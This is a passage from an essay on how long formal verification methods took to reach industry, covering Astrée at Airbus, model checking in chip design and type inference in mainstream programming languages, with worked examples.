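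By the summer of 2003 the 1,200 alarms were down to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program, and in November there were none. Astrée had proved automatically, in 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, that the 132,000 lines contained no runtime error. Cousot reports that an unnamed commercial analyser took three and a half days on the same program and raised 4,200 alarms, or one for every 31 lines. Astrée's inventors made this comparison on the program they had used to improve the tool, so it overstates how much better Astrée would be on other code. It does show what Airbus gained on its own code, since checking 4,200 alarms at half an hour each would keep one engineer busy for more than a year.

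### From the A380 to a product

In January 2004 the team turned to the A380's flight-control programs, which Airbus was still developing and testing. The main program was several times larger than the A340's and used features of C that the A340's did not, but it came from the same family, so most of the domains carried over. With some new settings and a few simple additional domains, the team reached zero alarms in November 2004. According to École Normale Supérieure, Airbus put the tool into operational use at the end of 2004, before the A380's first flight on 27 April 2005.

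Airbus was running Astrée on code it could still change, to clear that code for an aircraft that had not yet flown. That seems close enough to relying on the result to count as first use. So the tool dates from November 2003 and its first use from the end of 2004.

Airbus could hardly have relied on research software in the long term. Airlines keep their aircraft for over 20 years, and Airbus regularly modifies the software in that time, so it needed a supplier that would maintain the analyser. In 2008 the researchers' institutions decided to sell the rights to AbsInt, the German company that had taken part in Daedalus, and Astrée went on sale in December 2009, five years after its first use. AbsInt also did work that researchers rarely get round to. It added a graphical interface, kits that help customers show regulators that the tool works properly in their own setting, and a way to store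 engineers' annotations outside the source code, which the rules for critical software often forbid a checking tool to modify.

AbsInt is now Astrée's main developer and its only distributor. In 2024 Cousot said that Astrée had thousands of licensed users. Airbus is the best documented of them. Astrée has qualification kits for the car industry's safety standard as well as aviation's, so AbsInt evidently wants carmakers as customers too.

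A count of licences cannot date routine use, because it does not show how many companies would hold a product back because of an alarm. Routine use probably began soon after 2004 for Airbus's own fly-by-wire software, but the date for flight-control software in general remains uncertain. Regulation is not much help in dating it. Monniaux and Miné note that the US Food and Drug Administration began an initiative in 2010 to enforce static analysis of infusion pump software, but static analysis includes tools that miss errors.

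### Twenty-seven years or three?

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea date (1976 or 1977) | PolySpace's product date (January 1999) | 22 or 23 years |
| Idea date | Astrée's tool date (November 2003) | 26 or 27 years |
| Idea date | Astrée's first use (end of 2004) | 27 or 28 years |
| Idea date | Astrée's product date (December 2009) | 32 or 33 years |
| Airbus's first talks with the Cousots (January 1999) | Astrée's first use | Almost 6 years |
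| Start of work on Astrée (November 2001) | Astrée's first use | 3 years |

Abstract interpretation took less than 27 years to reach industry. PolySpace, a sound analyser built on the theory, was on sale by 1999, and Airbus had tried it on aircraft software. Industry may have used the theory even earlier. Deutsch co-wrote a 1998 conference paper on verifying the software of Ariane 5, and if the rocket's makers relied on his analyser, first use came no more than 22 years after the idea.

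The 27-year figure holds for proving that a large flight-control program contains no runtime errors without leaving thousands of warnings for people to check. PolySpace could not do this to Airbus's satisfaction, but it was a useful product and came about five years earlier. As with Hoare's assertions, it is best to treat the weaker and stronger versions as separate cases.

The three-year lag needs the same care, because it is counted from when the team began programming. By then, Airbus had been discussing the problem with the Cousots for almost three years and had taken part in a European project on it. The lag is about six years if counted from the first conversation.

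Even six years is short compared with 27, and several conditions made that speed possible. The basic theory was finished, and its creators were on the team. The programming language supplied the specification. One customer provided a real program that had run for a decade without a runtime error, so the researchers could reliably tell when an alarm was false. That customer also wrote its programs in a restricted form of C and generated some of the code automatically, for reasons unrelated to Astrée. Under these conditions, a formal method can go from prototype to shipped product within a few years.

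In 2004 Astrée could not analyse programs that request memory while they run or that carry out several tasks at the same time. The operating systems on an AI company's servers do both, so that version of Astrée could not have provided guarantees about them.

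## How long did model checking take to reach chip design?

The 2004 version of Astrée could not handle programs that carry out several tasks at once. Such programs are also hard to test, because their errors depend on the exact timing of events and often disappear when someone tries to reproduce them. Model checking began in the early 1980s to address this problem. Chip designers became its main users because nearly everything on a chip happens at once.

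Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, presented model checking in 1981. AT&T had designed a chip with a similar tool by 1989, companies began selling such tools between 1996 and 1998, and about a third of chip projects now use them. The wait was as short as 8 years or longer than 40, depending on which of these milestones counts as reaching chip design.

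### A circuit with four states

Temporal logic is a language for statements about how things change over time. Philosophers and linguists developed it to study arguments about time. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using it to reason about programs that run several tasks at once and ideally never finish, such as operating systems. Hoare's method of proof suited such programs badly because it was designed for programs that finish.

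Suppose two parts of a chip communicate over two wires. One part sets the request wire to 1 when it wants something, such as access to memory. The other sets the acknowledge wire to 1 when it has granted the request. Then the first part resets its wire to 0, and the second does the same. The pair of wires has four states:

| State | Request | Acknowledge | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
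| Idle | 0 | 0 | Idle, Waiting |
| Waiting | 1 | 0 | Granted |
| Granted | 1 | 1 | Releasing |
| Releasing | 0 | 1 | Idle |

The designer wants every request to receive an acknowledgement. In temporal logic this is

AG (request → AF acknowledge).

The letter A means "on every possible run", G means "at every moment", and F means "now or at some later moment". So AF acknowledge is true in a state if every run from that state has an acknowledgement, now or later. The whole formula requires this whenever the request wire is 1.

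The checker first finds all the states in which AF acknowledge is true. It starts by marking Granted and Releasing, because the acknowledge wire is 1 there. Then it works backwards, marking any state whose next states are all marked. It marks Waiting, which can only lead to Granted, but not Idle, because the circuit may stay idle forever. Another round adds no marks, so the marking has reached a fixed point and the checker stops. Waiting and Granted are the only states with a request, and both are marked, so the requirement holds.

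In Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), *Model Checking*, the lecture for their Turing Award, Emerson describes this calculation as solving an equation. If AX Z stands for "every next state is in Z", the marked set satisfies

Z = acknowledge ∨ AX Z,

where ∨ means "or". The set of all four states also satisfies the equation, but it wrongly includes Idle. The right answer is the smallest solution, and the checker finds it by starting with no marks and adding only the states that the equation forces it to add. The process must end because there are finitely many states.

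Now suppose the second part may delay its answer while it is busy, so that Waiting can lead either to Granted or back to Waiting. Waiting no longer gets a mark, because one of its next states, Waiting itself, has none. The requirement fails, and the checker can print a counterexample that goes from Idle to Waiting and stays there forever. A test could never show that the wait is endless, because any test has to stop at some point and the acknowledgement might still come later.

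The designer may reply that the second part never stays busy forever. Some checkers accept a fairness constraint, which limits the check to runs where a given condition keeps recurring. Adding one here would remove the counterexample, but then someone has to make sure the second part does become free again.

The user of a model checker supplies a circuit and a requirement but no proof. Clarke thought the counterexamples, which show how a circuit violates the requirement, were the most valuable part, and he knew people who used model checking only to get them. The first checkers did not produce any. Michael Browne, a student of Clarke's, added the feature in 1984.

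### Too many states

Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so a circuit with 250 bits can have 2²⁵⁰ states, or about 10⁷⁵. Researchers call this state explosion.

The tools of the 1980s could handle only tiny circuits. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that he doubted his and Emerson's first algorithm could have handled a thousand states. Their next program, EMC, managed between 10,000 and 100,000, at about 100 states per second, but a circuit with just 17 bits of memory can have more than 100,000. EMC still found previously unknown errors in several published circuits, and Bud Mishra, another student of Clarke's, used model checking to find an error in a standard textbook on chip design.

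In the autumn of 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a model checker could describe a whole set of states with a formula instead of listing them one by one. For instance, the formula "request = 1" describes half of all combinations of bits, however many bits there are.

McMillan stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams, in a form developed by Randal Bryant. Each diagram is a chart of yes/no questions about single bits, always asked in the same order. It keeps only one copy of identical parts and leaves out any question whose answer makes no difference.

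Two 32-bit registers can hold the same number in about 4.3 billion ways. A diagram can represent all of these states with 96 nodes, each testing one bit, if it tests the first bit of each register, then the second bit of each, and so on. This order takes only three nodes per pair of bits because the diagram only has to keep track of the bit it has just read. If it tests all 32 bits of one register before the other, it has to keep track of the entire number, which takes billions of nodes.

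This approach, called symbolic model checking, carries out each round of marking on the diagrams, so the work depends on the size of the diagrams and not directly on the number of states. In 1990, McMillan, Clarke and others reported checking examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements reached 10¹²⁰. Several other groups independently had the same idea around 1990.

A good order for the questions can be hard to find, and for some formulas none exists. For example, in a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagram for the middle digit of the product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order.

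In the late 1990s Clarke's group introduced an alternative called bounded model checking. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a run of a given length that breaks the requirement. Clarke gives an example in which the solver took 69 seconds to find an error that needed 37 steps, in a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements. By 2009 he thought bounded model checking was probably the most widely used form of model checking.

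### The first chips

Pnueli's 1977 paper already contained a proof that a machine could in principle decide such requirements for any finite-state system. In his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke asks whether this makes Pnueli the inventor of model checking. But the work Pnueli cited did not show how to do the check efficiently. Clarke and Emerson presented their algorithm in May 1981, and Queille and Sifakis described theirs in a technical report that June and at a conference in 1982. The idea therefore dates from 1981, although some accounts say 1980.

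Few people were interested in model checking at first. According to Clarke, theoreticians thought the idea was trivial and system builders thought it was too theoretical. Most formal methods researchers at the time were using pen and paper to prove programs of fewer than 50 lines correct.

Robert Kurshan, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, was working on a similar tool, COSPAN. He came to it from automata theory and at first didn't know the relevant literature. Between 1987 and 1989, he and a few AT&T engineers used COSPAN to design a chip that handled network data packets. AT&T's marketing department had rejected the chip because it would take an estimated 30 staff-years, so the project manager ran the work off the record. The team described the chip at four levels of detail, constructed each level to agree with the one above it, and checked more than 200 properties.

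The work took 6 staff-years, and the chip passed its system tests. It ran at only half the expected speed, because the team had simplified the design to make it easier to verify. These figures come from Kurshan, who had reason to present the project favorably. Still, the design depended on the checker throughout, so 1989 is a reasonable date of first use. Because Kurshan had started independently, the eight years from 1981 to 1989 show how soon this kind of method reached a chip, rather than how long Clarke and Emerson's paper took to have an effect.

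*Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) includes two later cases, each told by an engineer from the company concerned. The first is a Fujitsu switching chip with about 111,000 logic gates. In field tests, some data appeared twice and some disappeared, but only after several seconds of operation. Reproducing the fault in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of clock cycles.

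Masahiro Fujita, Ben Chen and their colleagues turned to SMV, McMillan's symbolic model checker. The whole chip was too large for SMV to check, so Chen began with the part the engineers suspected most, a buffer that releases data in the order it arrived. He found nothing wrong with it, and eventually determined that all the main parts were correct, so the fault had to be in how they were connected. He wrote a small model of the connections, leaving out hardware that was clearly unrelated and making the data path as narrow as he could. SMV took less than half an hour to find that the same address could appear in the buffer twice, causing one piece of data to overwrite another. The shortest way to reach the error took more than 50 clock cycles.

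The second case is a Bell Labs chip for decoding digital television signals. Engineers wanted to know whether the buffers in its receiver could ever overflow. They used FormalCheck, a product that Bell Labs had developed from COSPAN. One engineer named the components that probably mattered, and the program worked out which others to include. After about 90 seconds, it found a condition that blocked data from leaving a buffer while more kept arriving. The counterexample was 2,000 clock cycles long because the buffer had to fill up first.

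The engineers corrected the design and ran the check again, and FormalCheck proved that the buffers could not overflow. It searched 2.5 million states instead of the estimated 10³⁰ in the full model. This account comes from someone who worked on such tools at Bell Labs, and nobody publishes a list of the checks that ran out of memory. Still, the two cases show that by the mid-1990s model checkers could find faults in commercial chips that simulation had missed or could hardly reach.

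Both cases also relied on an engineer's judgment about what to leave out. In the Fujitsu case, Chen built the simplified model of the chip by hand, and the result was only as good as that model. FormalCheck tested its own simplifications, so any error it reported was also an error in the full design.

When their article appeared in June 1996, Clarke and Kurshan counted at least four commercial tools "released or announced". Two of these did only equivalence checking, which tests whether two versions of a circuit behave the same way. The others were FormalCheck and Viewlogic's CheckOff. Kurshan later wrote that FormalCheck went on sale to outside customers in 1998. Model checking therefore became a product between 1996 and 1998, 15 to 17 years after the idea, which is close to Redwine and Riddle's average of 17.

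### The Pentium bug

In mid-1994 people discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, and in January 1995 Intel announced a $475 million charge against its earnings. According to Clarke and Kurshan, Intel explained that the processor looked up values in a table during division, and that engineers had put the table into the hardware with a faulty script, which left out a few essential entries. The design of the table was probably correct, so a proof about the design alone would have missed the error.

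The dates partly support the idea that this expensive mistake persuaded the industry to adopt formal verification. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, shows that Intel formed a research group for formal verification in early 1995, within months of the discovery. Two of the company's leading processor teams also started using a model checker that year.

But Intel was interested in formal verification before the bug. From 1990 to 1994 it helped fund academic research on verifying arithmetic circuits. Kurshan also visited Intel's Israeli site in 1990, where engineers asked him to check the cache protocol of the P5, the processor that Intel later sold as the Pentium. (A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and the protocol keeps the copies consistent.) The engineers had simulated the protocol for 13 months and knew of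 no problems. Kurshan modelled it in COSPAN. Each time the tool reported an error, the engineers explained what was wrong with his model and he corrected it. After ten days, the tool reported an error in version 19 of the model that the engineers couldn't explain as a modelling mistake, because it was a real bug in the P5.

Intel then tried to license COSPAN. It offered $250,000, AT&T asked for $2.5 million, and the talks collapsed after a year. So by about 1991, Intel had seen a model checker find a fault that 13 months of simulation had missed, and was willing to pay for the tool.

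The division bug was also in the kind of circuit that model checkers handled worst. In 1996, Clarke and Kurshan still thought that arithmetic units might remain beyond purely automatic methods. Intel's solution was to combine an automatic tool with a theorem prover. For a circuit that computes A × B + C, the tool checks each stage bit by bit, and engineers then use the prover to show that the stages together give the right number. Intel's researchers tried an early method on parts of the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor, in 1995 and 1996, and had verified its whole arithmetic unit by 1998. Production use began in 1999.

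So Intel took about five years to make verification a regular part of designing the kind of circuit whose bug had cost it $475 million, even though it had money and four years of earlier research. The bug probably sped up adoption, since Intel set up its research group soon afterwards. We don't know by how much, because there is no similar company without such a bug to compare it with.

There is less evidence that the Pentium bug sped up adoption in the rest of the industry. AT&T had released FormalCheck to its own engineers in 1993, before anyone knew about the bug. Kurshan thinks the half-billion-dollar bug made companies fully appreciate that their designs were becoming too complex to test, but he says companies such as Intel and IBM had begun to see this around 1990.

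### Inside Intel's design teams

Limor Fix, who worked on these tools at Intel, describes their adoption in another chapter of Grumberg and Veith. The first system, Prover, combined an improved version of SMV with Intel's own language for writing requirements. Two teams designing Intel's leading processors used it from 1995 to 1999 and found serious bugs, some of which other tools would have caught much later or not at all.

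They applied Prover only to selected areas, where new functions made errors likely or where the requirements were obvious, as in arithmetic. Even so, the tool's capacity was too small, so they had to check each module separately. This meant making assumptions about the signals from neighbouring modules and then verifying those assumptions. People lost track of which assumptions they needed and sometimes could not tell whether two modules' proofs relied on each other.

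Teams found bugs sooner when they checked a design early, before simulation could start. But the design was still changing then, and each change meant rewriting requirements and assumptions, so teams ended up using Prover fairly late. More of the users were testers than designers, although designers found more bugs with less effort because they knew what the circuit was supposed to do.

Writing the requirements was the hardest part. Designers struggled to learn a temporal language and to write requirements that didn't simply repeat the details of the circuit. Nobody could tell whether the list of requirements was complete. Fix's main conclusion from these years was that formal verification had to replace some existing work or fit into it with as little extra effort as possible.

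The second generation of tools did the latter. Intel developed a new language, ForSpec, one version of which let designers write requirements as assertions in the code describing the circuit. Simulators checked each assertion whenever they ran the design. The model checker could also try to prove the same assertion, or use it as an assumption about a neighbouring module. If an assertion was too complex to prove, it still served as a check in simulation. Fix mainly credits these two changes, writing assertions in the code and using them for both simulation and model checking, with moving Intel from limited to widespread deployment. She gives no year for the shift, but it happened after 1999 and before her chapter appeared in 2008.

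Microsoft had ended up using Hoare's assertions as checks during testing, a weaker use than proof. At Intel, though, this use gave designers a reason to write the assertions that formal verification needed.

Intel donated ForSpec in 2003 to Accellera, an industry body that sets standards for chip design. The Property Specification Language (PSL), which includes large parts of ForSpec, became a standard of the engineering organisation IEEE in 2005. Another standard, SystemVerilog Assertions, adopted much of the version of ForSpec that designers write inside their code.

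### Procedural or technical?

Kurshan's chapter in Grumberg and Veith gives the most detailed account of why model checking took so long to reach chip design. He claims that the obstacles were "procedural, not technical", and that the technology was always well ahead of its use.

He describes two main obstacles. The first was that companies would have had to change how they worked, because engineers could simulate a whole chip but could only model-check parts of it, and someone had to write down what each part was supposed to do. The designers knew, but companies considered their time too valuable, and the testers often could not work it out. The second was that each tool had its own language for requirements. A company could not try several tools on the same design without rewriting the requirements for each one, so it had to choose a tool without a direct comparison.

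After the packet chip, Kurshan expected many requests for help, but none came. The team that had just succeeded with COSPAN told him that it could not repeat the method without him and could not rely on research software that nobody was committed to maintaining. It sent him to the group that supported AT&T's design tools, which said it would consider COSPAN once 20 development teams had asked for it. Kurshan calculated that this would take 40 years at two years per project.

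Intel's offer ended the deadlock, because AT&T's managers wondered why they had no use for a tool that Intel wanted. Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, paid the support group $500,000 to get started. Serious work on the product began in 1993, and it went on sale in 1998. The packet chip had shown in 1989 that the method could work, so most of the nine years in between went into finding an organisation willing to support the tool and turning it into a product.

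Equivalence checking avoided both of Kurshan's obstacles. It compares two versions of a circuit, so nobody has to write requirements or change how they design. It also took about 20 years to be adopted, though Kurshan presents it as a case of easy adoption. He says that its main ideas existed by about 1980 and that it was in general use by the turn of the century. By his account, the obstacle at first was technical, since capacity was too limited until binary decision diagrams arrived.

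Clarke similarly recalled that his group was "still not able to handle industrial designs" with EMC, which could check about 40,000 states. Kurshan himself calls it essential that a tool can check a typical block of a chip. COSPAN could explore about a million states in 1986, equivalent to some 20 bits of memory. Binary decision diagrams raised the limit to between 100 and 200 bits. The packet chip could be checked under the earlier limit only because an expert spent two years dividing the problem into small enough pieces.

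So Kurshan's claim holds better for the 1990s than for the 1980s. Before about 1990, the tools needed a great deal of expert help to check the blocks that engineers were designing. After that, they could check many of these blocks, but companies still took another decade or so to adopt them widely. That later delay came mostly from support, standards and working habits. Better tools also helped, because a checker that can handle larger blocks needs fewer assumptions about neighbouring ones, so engineers had to change their habits less.

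Kurshan also argues that companies changed their methods only when testing as usual had become more expensive than changing. This is plausible, since he puts testing at 50% to 80% of the cost of developing a chip. But he gives no figures for the cost of changing, so any company's adoption of the tools can be taken as proof that testing had become more expensive. His advice to introduce a new method in small steps, each with a visible benefit, is easier to check against the record. Intel did roughly this when it put assertions into the designers' code.

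Standards mattered as well. Kurshan calls Accellera's 2003 standard the last great enabler and thinks it finally opened up the market, because companies could then run competing tools on the same requirements. He adds that the standard was meant mainly to make simulation easier, and that model checking benefited by luck.

It is uncertain whether AI can remove such obstacles, and chip verifiers' own use of AI suggests caution. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of 604 survey participants use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly.

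### How common is it now?

Most figures on current use come from a survey that the Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports from this survey that 35% of chip designs use formal property checking, in which engineers write the requirements themselves, and 32% use automatic checks, in which the tool supplies them. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*, written by an advocate of the method, also puts property checking at more than a third of projects.

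These numbers may overstate how much the method is used. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported use to ready-made applications that run a fixed set of checks for non-experts. A project that runs one of these applications on one block presumably counts as a user, just like a project that proves hundreds of requirements.

Growth has been slow and steady. Siemens (2019) found that use of property checking had grown by 5.4% a year since 2012, a rate that doubles use in about 13 years. It also warned that a rising number of small projects, which often have less mature methods, could distort the trend. Surveys from 2024 onwards are hard to compare with earlier ones because Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants (*Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*). Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional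 Verification Study* (2026) again describes formal verification as more widely adopted over the past 20 years.

Chips have not become easier to get right as checking has increased. In Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), only 14% of projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, the lowest share in two decades. Part of the fall could come from a change that year in how participants were recruited. The report attributes it to increasingly complex designs, so formal methods may be helping, but not enough to keep up with the complexity.

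The method is much better established among makers of large processors. O'Leary says that Intel applies formal verification to virtually all the arithmetic circuits in its processors and graphics chips, and that IBM and AMD use similar approaches. Intel's engineers check other parts of a design mainly with bounded model checking. Adoption was uneven even at Intel. In 2017, *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, by KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, was still about how to bring the method into general use on Intel's graphics chips.

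| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea date (1981) | AT&T's packet chip, first use (1989) | 8 years |
| Idea date | Intel's processor teams start using Prover (1995) | 14 years |
| Idea date | First model checkers on sale for chips (1996 to 1998) | 15 to 17 years |
| Idea date | PSL becomes an IEEE standard (2005) | 24 years |
| Idea date | Use in 40% of all chip projects | Unfinished, more than 40 years |
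| Symbolic model checking published (1990) | First model checkers on sale for chips | 6 to 8 years |
| Discovery of the Pentium bug (1994) | Production use on Intel's arithmetic circuits (1999) | 5 years |

The 40% in the table is the lower of Redwine and Riddle's two thresholds for popular use. Pfleeger would object to counting every chip project, because a small, simple chip may gain little from model checking. Among makers of complex processors, routine use probably began in the early 2000s, about 20 to 25 years after model checking was first proposed.

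## How long did type inference take to reach mainstream programming languages?

Chip designers disliked writing requirements for a model checker, and programmers have long had a similar complaint about types. Many languages make them write the type of each variable before the type checker can run. With type inference, the compiler works out the types itself, so programmers get the checking with less writing.

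Robin Milner, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, published an algorithm in 1978 that can infer every type in a program. Programmers could leave out the types of variables in C# from 2007, in C++ from 2011 and in Java from 2018, 29 to 40 years later. None of these languages uses Milner's full algorithm, so type inference reached the mainstream on these dates only if a weaker version counts.

### Types that fit many values

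The function `length`, which counts the characters in a text, has the type Text → Int, because it takes a text and returns a whole number. A compiler with this information can reject `length(5)` before the program runs. Other functions are polymorphic, meaning they work on many types of value. For example, a function that reverses a list does the same thing whether the list holds numbers or texts, so its type is List of A → List of A, where A stands for any type.

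In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) wanted to combine polymorphism with type checking. Lisp let programmers write general list functions freely, but it had no type discipline, so a small mistake could cause a baffling bug much later. Algol 68 checked types so rigidly that it ruled out this style of programming. Milner proved that a program that passes his checker cannot "go wrong", for instance by adding a number to a truth value. This is a weak specification, since a program can add values of the right types and still get the wrong answer. But programmers get the proof automatically every time they compile.

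### Working out a type by hand

Take a function that applies f to x, and then applies f again to the result:

`twice(f, x) = f(f(x))`

The program has no written types, so the algorithm gives each unknown type a letter. For each function call, it collects an equation that sets the function's type equal to (type of the argument) → (type of the result).

| Part of the program | Its type | Equation |
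|---|---|---|
| `f` | F | none |
| `x` | X | none |
| `f(x)` | R | F = X → R |
| `f(f(x))` | S | F = R → S |

In the last row the argument is `f(x)`, which has type R. Both equations describe F, so

X → R = R → S.

Two function types are equal only if their inputs are equal and their outputs are equal. This gives X = R and R = S, so all three letters stand for the same type. Writing A for it, the solution is F = A → A, X = A, R = A and S = A. The function therefore has the type

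`twice` : (A → A, A) → A.

`twice` takes a function from some type A to the same type A, and a value of type A. If `addOne` has type Int → Int, then `twice(addOne, 5)` makes A equal to Int, and the result, 7, is an Int. But `twice(length, "abc")` needs A to be both Text and Int, which is impossible, so the compiler rejects the call. It is right to do so, because the second step would try to take the length of the number 3.

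This procedure for solving equations between types is called unification. Milner took it from J. A. Robinson's 1965 paper on automated theorem proving. Milner's algorithm solves each equation as soon as it arises, while the version above collects the equations first. Lecture notes from Northeastern University describe the version above as later and more modular. Both algorithms infer the same type.

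The type is also the most general one, because any other correct type for `twice` replaces A with something more specific. Milner's 1978 paper left open whether his algorithm always finds the most general type. *Principal type-schemes for functional programs* (Damas and Milner, 1982) proved that it does for the part of the language without assignment.

### Why `let` makes a type general

Consider the identity function, which returns whatever it receives:

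```
let same(x) = x
in (same(3), same("three"))
```

The body of `same` contains no calls, so it produces no equations, and its type is A → A with nothing known about A. Because the program introduces `same` with `let`, the algorithm generalises this type to "A → A, for every type A" and gives each use its own copy of the type. The first use has type B → B with B = Int, and the second has type C → C with C = Text, so the program type-checks.

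Now suppose that the function arrives as a parameter:

`both(g) = (g(3), g("three"))`

Here g has a single unknown type G for the whole body. The two calls give G = Int → R and G = Text → S, which would make Int equal to Text. The algorithm therefore rejects `both`, even if the program only passes it `same`. The compiler can infer from the definition of `same` that it works for every type, but a caller of `both` could pass any function as g, including `addOne`. Damas and Milner's example applies the identity function to itself, which the algorithm accepts if the function is defined with `let` and rejects if it is a parameter.

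A compiler must not generalise every letter, however:

```
label(a) =
  let tag(y) = (a, y)
  in (tag(1), tag("one"))
```

The function `tag` pairs its input with `a`. Its type is B → (A, B), where A is the type of `a`. B can differ between the two uses of `tag`, but A must stay the same because both uses contain the same `a`. Milner's rule therefore generalises only letters that do not occur in the type of an enclosing parameter. He described the interaction between parameters and `let` as the core of his approach.

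### Which year is the idea date?

Hindley (1969), in *The Principal Type-Scheme of an Object in Combinatory Logic*, had already shown how to find the most general type for expressions in a logical notation for functions. Milner learned of this only after doing his own work, and credited Hindley with apparently being the first to see that unification suited the problem. People now call the method Hindley–Milner inference. But Hindley's notation was not a programming language and had no local declarations, which is where `let` matters. Later language designers took the method from Milner, so its idea date is 1978. Starting from 1969 would add nine years to every lag.

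Milner's type checker was in use before he published the theory behind it. It was part of ML, a language for writing proofs in the Edinburgh proof system LCF, so type inference came out of a formal methods project. In 1978 Milner reported that the checker had been running for nearly two years and had caught a significant proportion of programming errors. By 1982 people were using ML in other research and to teach undergraduates.

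The full algorithm then spread from LCF through Edinburgh ML to Standard ML, whose first definition dates from 1990, and to OCaml and F#, according to slides by former Edinburgh researcher Benjamin Pierce, published by Chariot Solutions. Haskell, another language built around functions, also appeared in 1990, with an extended form of Hindley–Milner. Microsoft began shipping F# with Visual Studio in 2010, so a large vendor was supporting the method 32 years after Milner's paper. An exact product date is hard to fix because universities maintained most of the earlier compilers.

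### Where the equations stop working

Most professional programmers in these decades used other languages, such as C, C++ and later Java. These languages have features that the small language in Milner's proofs lacks, and some of those features interfere with the algorithm more than others.

Assignment, the ability to change a variable, can make the inferred types wrong. Suppose `remember(z)` adds z to a hidden list and returns the whole list. The algorithm would infer the type A → List of A, for every A. A program could call `remember(2)` and then `remember(true)`. The second call would return a list containing both 2 and true, although its inferred type is a list of truth values. Milner found this problem himself and called a good general treatment an open problem. ML avoids it by forbidding functions to change polymorphic variables defined outside them, which is tolerable in a language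 where programmers seldom use assignment.

Overloading lets one name stand for several operations. Most languages, for example, use + to add both whole numbers and fractions, which the machine does differently. The function `double(x) = x + x` could therefore have type Int → Int or Real → Real. The type A → A covers both, but it would also wrongly allow `double` to be applied to truth values. No type in Milner's system fits exactly. He left overloading out but thought it could probably be added on top. Haskell later added it by extending the types themselves, so that a programmer can write "A → A, for every A that has addition".

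Subtyping is the hardest feature to combine with type inference. Int is a subtype of Real if a program may use a whole number wherever it expects a real one. Object-oriented languages such as Java depend on subtyping, because programmers define a general class and then more specific classes that can stand in for it. Unification solves equations between types, and subtyping turns those equations into inequalities.

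The function `twice` shows the damage. Let `round` take a Real and return an Int. Then `twice(round, 2.5)` makes sense, because the Int from the first step can serve as a Real in the second. The equations, however, require the input and output of f to have the same type, so a plain Hindley–Milner checker rejects the call. A checker that allows subtyping can accept it by setting A to Real, but it then gives the result the type Real, although `round` always returns an Int. A type that loses nothing is

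(P → Q, P) → Q, provided that Q is a subtype of P.

Each further call can add another such condition, so the inferred types grow, and so do the error messages.

Sometimes no choice of type is best. *Local Type Inference* (Pierce and Turner, 1997) gives the example of a function that takes no input and returns a function from A to A. The result has type Int → Int if the compiler picks Int for A, and Real → Real if it picks Real. Neither can replace the other, because the first cannot accept 2.5 and the second might return 2.5 where the program needs a whole number. The call doesn't contain enough information for the compiler to tell which is right.

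By the late 1990s, researchers had combined subtyping with Hindley–Milner inference in theory, but Pierce and Turner noted that practical checkers based on this work were not widely used. In 1994, J. B. Wells proved that no algorithm can infer every type for a powerful kind of polymorphism in which a function can require a polymorphic function as its input.

### Inferring less

Pierce and Turner blamed part of the gap between theory and practice on researchers' interest in complete type inference for programs with no annotations. A complete method must find a type whenever one exists. They gave up completeness and judged that the annotations worth inferring were those that were "both common and silly".

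For "Local Type Inference" (1998), Benjamin Pierce and David Turner measured about 160,000 lines of ML code by several programming teams. On average, the type checker filled in the type for a use of a polymorphic function on every third line. Local variables appeared every 12 lines. Anonymous functions, usually written in place to pass to another function, appeared once in 10 to 100 lines, depending on style. Local function definitions were rare, at one in 66 lines in all but one of the programs. A compiler that inferred the frequent cases and required type annotations only on named functions would therefore spare programmers most of the work of writing types. The sample favours this design a little, because ML programmers were used to full inference, and code written in another style would give different counts.

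Their method, local type inference, passes information only between neighbouring parts of a program. It works in two ways.

When a program calls a polymorphic function, the compiler uses the arguments to choose the types that make the result as specific as possible. In `same(3)`, the type parameter A could be Int or Real, and the compiler picks Int. If there is no best choice, it reports an error or relies on type information from the surrounding code.

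The other technique carries type information from a function to its argument. If `apply` expects a function of type Int → Int, and a programmer passes it the anonymous function "take x, return x + 1", the compiler infers that x is an Int. If the same anonymous function stands alone, the compiler has no context from which to infer the type of x, so the programmer must supply it.

Under these rules, the programmer who defines `twice` has to write its type. Callers can still leave out the type that A stands for, which is the saving that matters most often. Some programs that need no annotations in ML do need them under local inference, so slides from Inria describe the method as "Not conservative over ML".

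Hosoya's *How Good Is Local Type Inference?* gives another reason to prefer local inference. Programmers need to predict what types the compiler will infer and understand its error messages, and both are easier when each type depends only on nearby code.

### What the designers did

*Local Contextual Type Inference* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls local type inference the main technique in Java, C#, TypeScript, Flow and Scala. Scala had the most direct link to the research, because its designer, Martin Odersky, helped refine the method in a 2001 paper and released the language about three years later.

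C++ has a simpler form of type inference. In `auto x = 3.14`, the compiler gives x the type of the value on the right. This needs no unification, since the compiler has to work out the type of 3.14 anyway. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, had the feature working in his compiler in early 1984, but according to ACCU's *Auto*, an article for C++ programmers, he had to remove it because of "C compatibility problems". C at the time treated a variable declared without a type as an integer, so `auto x = 3.14` was already legal and stored 3.

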